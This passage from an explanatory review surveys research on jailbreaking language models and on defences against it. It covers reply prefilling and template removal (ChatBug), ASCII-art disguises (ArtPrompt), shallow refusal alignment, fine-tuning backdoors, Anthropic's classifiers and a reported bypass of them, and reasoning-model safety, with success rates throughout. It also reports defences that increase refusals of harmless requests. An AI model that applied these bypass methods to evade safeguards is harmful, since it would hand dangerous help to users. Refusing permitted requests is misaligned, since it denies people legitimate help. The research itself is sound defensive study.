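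Their own method is simpler and relies on their finding that safety-trained models begin refusals in very similar ways. In their samples, refusals from GPT-5.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 always started with "I". The method forces a typical refusal token at the start of every reply, including replies to harmless questions, and the model continues from there. On Qwen2.5, this kept the success rates of five of eight attacks to 4% or less, but the other three still succeeded in 34% to 38% of cases. It also raised the share of harmless questions on sensitive subjects that Gemma 2 refused from 12.0% to 20.8%.

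Other researchers check for harm throughout the reply. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from the observation that jailbroken models sometimes add a disclaimer after giving harmful content. At a random fifth of the generation steps, their software adds the beginning of a warning to the unfinished reply, and a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model measures how likely the warning is to continue with "illegal and unethical". If the probability is high enough, the software stops the reply and returns a refusal.

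Averaged over seven attacks on Qwen2.5, this method blocked 95.1% of attempts. SafeDecoding blocked 32.7%, barely more than the 31.0% that failed with no defence. Both papers proposed a rival method, and SafeDecoding may have been tuned less carefully than the rival in each. Still, two separate groups found SafeDecoding unreliable on Qwen2.5, which suggests that the strong results on Vicuna don't carry over to every model.

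According to *TrajGuard* (2026), most decoding defences need extra training, as SafeDecoding does. TrajGuard avoids this by monitoring the base model's internal states during generation. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) uses only the probabilities of the first token to block requests that look harmful before the reply begins. The paper lists refusals of harmless requests as a common problem with decoding defences.

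### Classifiers on deployed models

In *ChatBug*, Jiang and colleagues expected separate detectors to work against their attacks, but wrote that developers used them less often than other defences because they caused delays and false alarms. There were exceptions even in 2024, as Xu and colleagues had already cited research showing that the chatbots Bing Chat and Bard filtered content. Detection has since become a central part of Anthropic's defence of its Claude models.

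Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Developers trained both on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what to allow. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, so the concerns in *ChatBug* had some basis.

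Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways around the first system. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through innocent text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. Such disguises also worsen the model's performance, as they did in *ArtPrompt*. On a test of advanced science questions, two of these attacks cut the model's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

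The new system evaluates each answer together with the request. First, a linear probe checks the model's internal activity for signs of harm, which takes very little computing because that activity has already been calculated. Anything the probe flags goes to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier. The probe can be quite sensitive because a false alarm at the first stage adds a little computing but does not produce a refusal. Anthropic puts the total extra computing at about 1% and refusals of harmless queries at 0.05%.

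Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts to jailbreak the new system over more than 1,700 hours. They found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on most harmful requests in a given area. Testing of the earlier system found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the testers would have found about four in the new one, so finding only one is encouraging but could partly be luck.

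These defences suit companies that run their own models. Someone who downloads an open model can leave out a classifier or SafeDecoding as easily as they can leave out the chat template.

False alarms have become a problem again with more capable models. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers cautiously, and they covered most requests about biology and chemistry and many about cybersecurity. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests, which occur in under 5% of sessions. A public bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic said that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch.

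Amazon researchers soon found a technique that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Within three weeks of the launch, it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic still trains the model to refuse and describes classifiers as one of several layers of protection, none of which is perfect alone.

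## Do other studies agree, and do the findings hold for newer models?

Other researchers have found weaknesses like those in *ArtPrompt* and *ChatBug*, but they disagree about the cause. None of the three main explanations covers all the results from Niu and co-authors.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that competing objectives are one of two ways safety training fails. Training pushes a chatbot to produce likely text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two goals against the third. For example, the prompt can tell the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. That instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, after which a refusal is very unlikely. Replacing the phrase with a plain greeting stopped GPT-4 from giving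 the harmful answers.

The second is mismatched generalization, which happens when a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training doesn't cover. Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does. For instance, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could follow requests written in a common computer encoding, but their training data probably included few or no refusals of such requests.

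Attacks based on these two ideas worked on over 96% of the requests tested, including all 32 taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, whatever its quality, so the figure may overstate how much help an attacker would get.

ArtPrompt fits mismatched generalization fairly well. Fine-tuning made GPT-3.5 much better at reading text pictures but hardly any safer, as expected when an ability grows without matching safety training. The fit is imperfect because the explanation assumes that a model can understand the input, and the models in *ArtPrompt* read the pictures badly. ChatBug involves both kinds of failure. Removing the chat template means the request no longer matches the format of the refusal examples, while writing the start of the reply for the model uses its preference for likely text against its safety training.

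Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve either problem. Scale doesn't remove the conflict between objectives, and it may widen the gap between what a model can understand and what it has learned to refuse.

### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked at the reply instead of the request. They call safety alignment shallow if it changes the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, just enough to produce a basic refusal. (The base model is the model before fine-tuning.)

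They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far apart two sets of probabilities are. At each position in a reply, it is

D = Σ p_aligned(v) × log(p_aligned(v) / p_base(v))

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, and both models see the same request and the same reply so far. The result is zero if the models agree exactly. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that only two tokens are possible. If the safety-trained model gives them 90% and 10% and the base model gives them 20% and 80%, the divergence is about 1.15. If the splits are 52–48 and 50–50, it is below 0.001.

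Qi and colleagues calculated how far safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma diverged from their base models along harmful answers to 330 requests. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would.

They also tested how much a refusal's opening words reduce harmful answers from models without safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. When they started its reply with "I cannot", this fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. The longer opening cut the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal.

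Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse after it has started a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

To repair this, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 256 examples that each combined a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the refusal came straight after the request, and half the time it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. The table gives attack success rates before and after this fine-tuning. HEx-PHI is the set of 330 harmful requests.

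| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied decoding settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The repair made the model slightly less helpful, lowering its win rate against a reference model from 51.8% to 49.5%. It almost eliminated the attack most similar to its training examples. But GCG, which changes only the request, still succeeded nearly one time in five, so shallowness is probably not the whole problem.

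SafeDecoding fits the shallow alignment account because it changes only two tokens and usually steers the whole reply. The ChatBug attack in which the attacker writes the start of the reply fits too. ArtPrompt doesn't obviously fit, since the model chooses its own first words. Shallow alignment can explain why the model keeps helping once it has started, but not why a picture of a word keeps it from starting with a refusal.

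The same idea applies to tampering during training. Six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, with the largest changes in the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues then penalized changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning. A backdoor that unlocked harmful answers worked 10.9% of the time with this penalty and 90.9% without it. The penalty would probably be much less effective against the brand-name and code backdoors in *CleanGen*, because the content they insert can appear anywhere in a reply.

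### A weakness of neural networks in general

The third explanation is that neural networks, whatever their task, tend to fail on inputs designed to defeat them. An image classifier, for example, can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. If jailbreaks are another case of this, the weakness isn't specific to safety training, and training on better examples of refusals may never remove it completely.

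Wei and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from adversarial examples. Jailbreaks bring out abilities the model has, rather than causing it to make mistakes. They also tend to be readable, and a single method can often work for many different requests.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the general view in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. They made reasoning models continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning. The share of safe answers from one 32-billion-parameter model fell from 72.2% to 35.1%. Flawed reasoning also led models to solve mathematics problems incorrectly and to refuse harmless requests more often. The models' tendency to follow a bad start therefore extends beyond unsafe answers, but this experiment provides little evidence about disguised requests like those in *ArtPrompt*.

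Tests with attacks that adapt to the target also fit this view. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed disguises almost always failed against those two models, while attacks that adjusted to the models' replies did best. Low success rates for fixed attacks such as ArtPrompt and ChatBug would therefore be weak evidence that a model is robust.

### What SafeChain found about reasoning

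A reasoning model could use its reasoning to notice that a request is harmful. In *SafeChain*, Jiang and colleagues tested 12 such models, including DeepSeek-R1, six smaller models trained on its reasoning, and early reasoning models from Google and Moonshot. They used 310 plain harmful requests from the StrongReject test and 250 jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak test.

No model did well on both plain requests and jailbreaks. QwQ, an open model from Alibaba, gave safe responses to 97.1% of the plain requests but only 64.0% of the jailbreaks. The best score on the jailbreaks was 67.2%.

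Long reasoning didn't make a model safer by itself. The researchers compared DeepSeek's R1-70B with the Llama model it was fine-tuned from, using 350 pairs of responses selected with the help of a safety classifier. A judge model rated Llama's response safer in 45.7% of the pairs and R1-70B's in 32.3%. Reasoning may not have caused the difference, because any further fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

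Jiang and colleagues then tried to make the models safer. Three methods needed no training: giving the model an empty reasoning section, giving it a short scripted thought, and forcing it to think for longer. They also fine-tuned models on two datasets of 40,000 examples. One, SafeChain, contains reasoning and answers from R1-70B, and the other contains direct answers from GPT-3.5 to the same instructions. The table gives results for R1-7B, with the share of safe responses in the first two columns of figures.

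| Method | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | Coding test (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 49.6% | 39.3% |
| Longer reasoning | 42.2% | 52.0% | not reported |
| Short scripted thought | 94.2% | 64.0% | not reported |
| Empty reasoning section | 99.7% | 89.2% | not reported |
| Fine-tuning on SafeChain | 53.4% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| Fine-tuning on direct answers | 95.2% | 96.8% | 14.5% |

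The empty section worked best among the methods that need no training. Jiang and colleagues took the idea from *ChatBug*. In their version, the developer makes the model safer by writing the start of its reply.

Some of the gain comes from how they measured safety. They judged the reasoning and the answer together, and an empty reasoning section contains nothing harmful. On StrongReject, 22.4% of the DeepSeek models' responses had unsafe reasoning but a safe answer, and another 36.5% had an unsafe answer. With empty reasoning, fewer than 5% of each tested model's responses were unsafe, so the answers must also have become much safer. The drawback is that the model can no longer reason, which is the point of using it.

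Fine-tuning on SafeChain kept the model's coding ability but left almost half of its responses to plain harmful requests unsafe. It did somewhat better on another small model, R1-8B, raising its StrongReject score from 46.6% to 62.3%. The improvement on WildJailbreak may not extend to other jailbreaks, because the training instructions came from the same collection as the test. SafeChain relies mainly on training, so unlike SafeDecoding and CleanGen, it needs no second model while the reasoning model is in use.

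### Setting the start of a reply in newer models

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, January 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering 32 open models. The three safest, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3-Next family, all reason before answering, and the researchers say reasoning plays an important role in their safety. Model size had no consistent effect, though in most families the larger models were more vulnerable, much as Wei and colleagues had warned.

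The benefit of reasoning depended on the attack. Ten of the models can answer with or without reasoning first. On one test without an added attack on their reasoning, four of these models gave unsafe responses an average of 16.3% of the time with reasoning and 9.3% without it. Counting only the final answers reduces the first figure to 10.8%, so most of the difference came from harmful material in the reasoning.

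Reasoning helped more when the attacker wrote the start of the reply. Under the stronger version of this attack, GPT-OSS-120B gave no unsafe responses to AdvBench requests when it reasoned, but 35.2% of its responses were unsafe when it didn't. Reasoning may give a model a chance to reconsider a bad opening. However, the attack still raised the average success rate across reasoning models by 34.6 percentage points.

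The experiment also isolated the effect of position by putting the same text at the end of the user's message, where it raised success rates by only 3 to 5 points. This is good evidence for the shallow-alignment account and for the *ChatBug* finding that it matters who appears to have written the text.

Li and colleagues also tried the attack on commercial models. The table gives success rates on AdvBench for six of them.

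| Model | Plain request | Start of reply supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77% | 83.85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.54% | 75.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.73% | 59.62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.50% | 7.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.92% | 3.46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.19% | 0.19% |

The result for Claude suggests real progress. The service let users set the start of a reply, and a similar attack in *ChatBug* had succeeded 68.3% of the time on Claude 3 Opus. The two papers used different text and measures, but the difference between their results is large. For GPT-5.2 and Grok, the researchers adapted the message format, so those services may not have treated the text as the start of a reply.

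### Training models to recover or decide

Peng and colleagues extended the idea behind Qi and colleagues' repair to reasoning. During reinforcement learning, they started some of the model's reasoning with unsafe thoughts when the request was harmful, or overcautious thoughts when it was harmless. The model earned a high reward only if it recovered and gave a suitable final answer.

On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this training worked much better than SafeChain. When the researchers supplied flawed reasoning, the model gave safe answers 98.7% of the time, against 60.4% after training on SafeChain. On WildJailbreak, the figures were 88.8% and 46.6%. The model also answered slightly more harmless requests than it did before this training. The training also helped against attacks that were not in its data, although GCG still succeeded about 12% of the time.

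Deliberative alignment also trains the model's reasoning. A teacher model receives a request and a written safety policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. Developers then remove the policy text, train a student model on the teacher's reasoning and answers, and often add reinforcement learning. This is meant to teach the student to reason about safety, not just to open with a refusal.

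Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested seven teacher models and six student models of up to 14 billion parameters. The students learned to reason about safety but kept some unsafe behaviour from their base models. When the researchers sampled eight replies to each request, many requests that had produced an unsafe reply got safe replies more than half the time. The students' internal states were also closer to those of their base models for unsafe replies than for safe ones.

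The researchers used this to choose the reply whose internal state was least like the base model's. Attack success rates fell by 28% to 35% on average across three tests. The method has to generate eight replies instead of one, and scores on two tests of general ability fell by about 8% and 11%. All the student models were fairly small, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial models.

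Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, instead trained models to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and only then a reply. They measured the KL divergence at each token between the trained model and an untrained one using the same format. The divergence was spread across the assessment, peaked around the decision and then faded. Overwriting the decision also changed the safety of the reply. Training can therefore move the safety decision beyond the first few tokens, though in this case the decision still came before the reply and largely determined it.

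After training, Qwen3-8B's average share of safe replies rose from 46.1% to 93.4% in conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns. But it also refused 26.4% of the harmless requests on one test, up from 7.2%. Ma and colleagues replayed scripted attacks and didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Do ArtPrompt and ChatBug still work?

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) cautions that older attacks may work less well on newer models than on their original targets. Researchers have retested ArtPrompt and ChatBug on recent open models, with mixed results.

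In *ASCII Attack*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran ArtPrompt on eleven open models, including Gemma 4 from March 2026. The success rate was 36.5% according to one judge model and 3.2% according to another. The first judge also labelled as harmful 42% of the replies to plain questions on the same topics. For each of the five judges, ArtPrompt's rate was either below the rate for plain questions or about one percentage point above it. These results give little sign that the ASCII art still helps an attacker on average, but the comparison is rough because the plain questions asked for explanations that models often gave.

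ChatBug's findings have held up better. In *TEMPLATEFUZZ*, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that removing the template from Llama 3 gave a 67.1% success rate, close to the 65.4% in the original paper. Llama 3 again refused reliably under a different template. The newer Qwen3-8B was more vulnerable to two substitute templates, which gave success rates of 37.5% and 56.7%, than to removing the template, which gave 12.5%. Plain requests succeeded less than 3% of the time on both models.

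Neither retest included the strongest commercial models of 2026. Broader tests suggest that those models differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found no universal jailbreaks for the latest Claude and GPT models, but several for Grok 4.5. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse.

Disguising a harmful request may also degrade a model's answers less as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 28 jailbreaks reduced Claude models' scores on ordinary tests. The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, but only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. In *ChatBug*, Llama 2 often failed to give useful help even when ArtPrompt had kept it from refusing. A more capable model is less likely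 to be protected by such failures.
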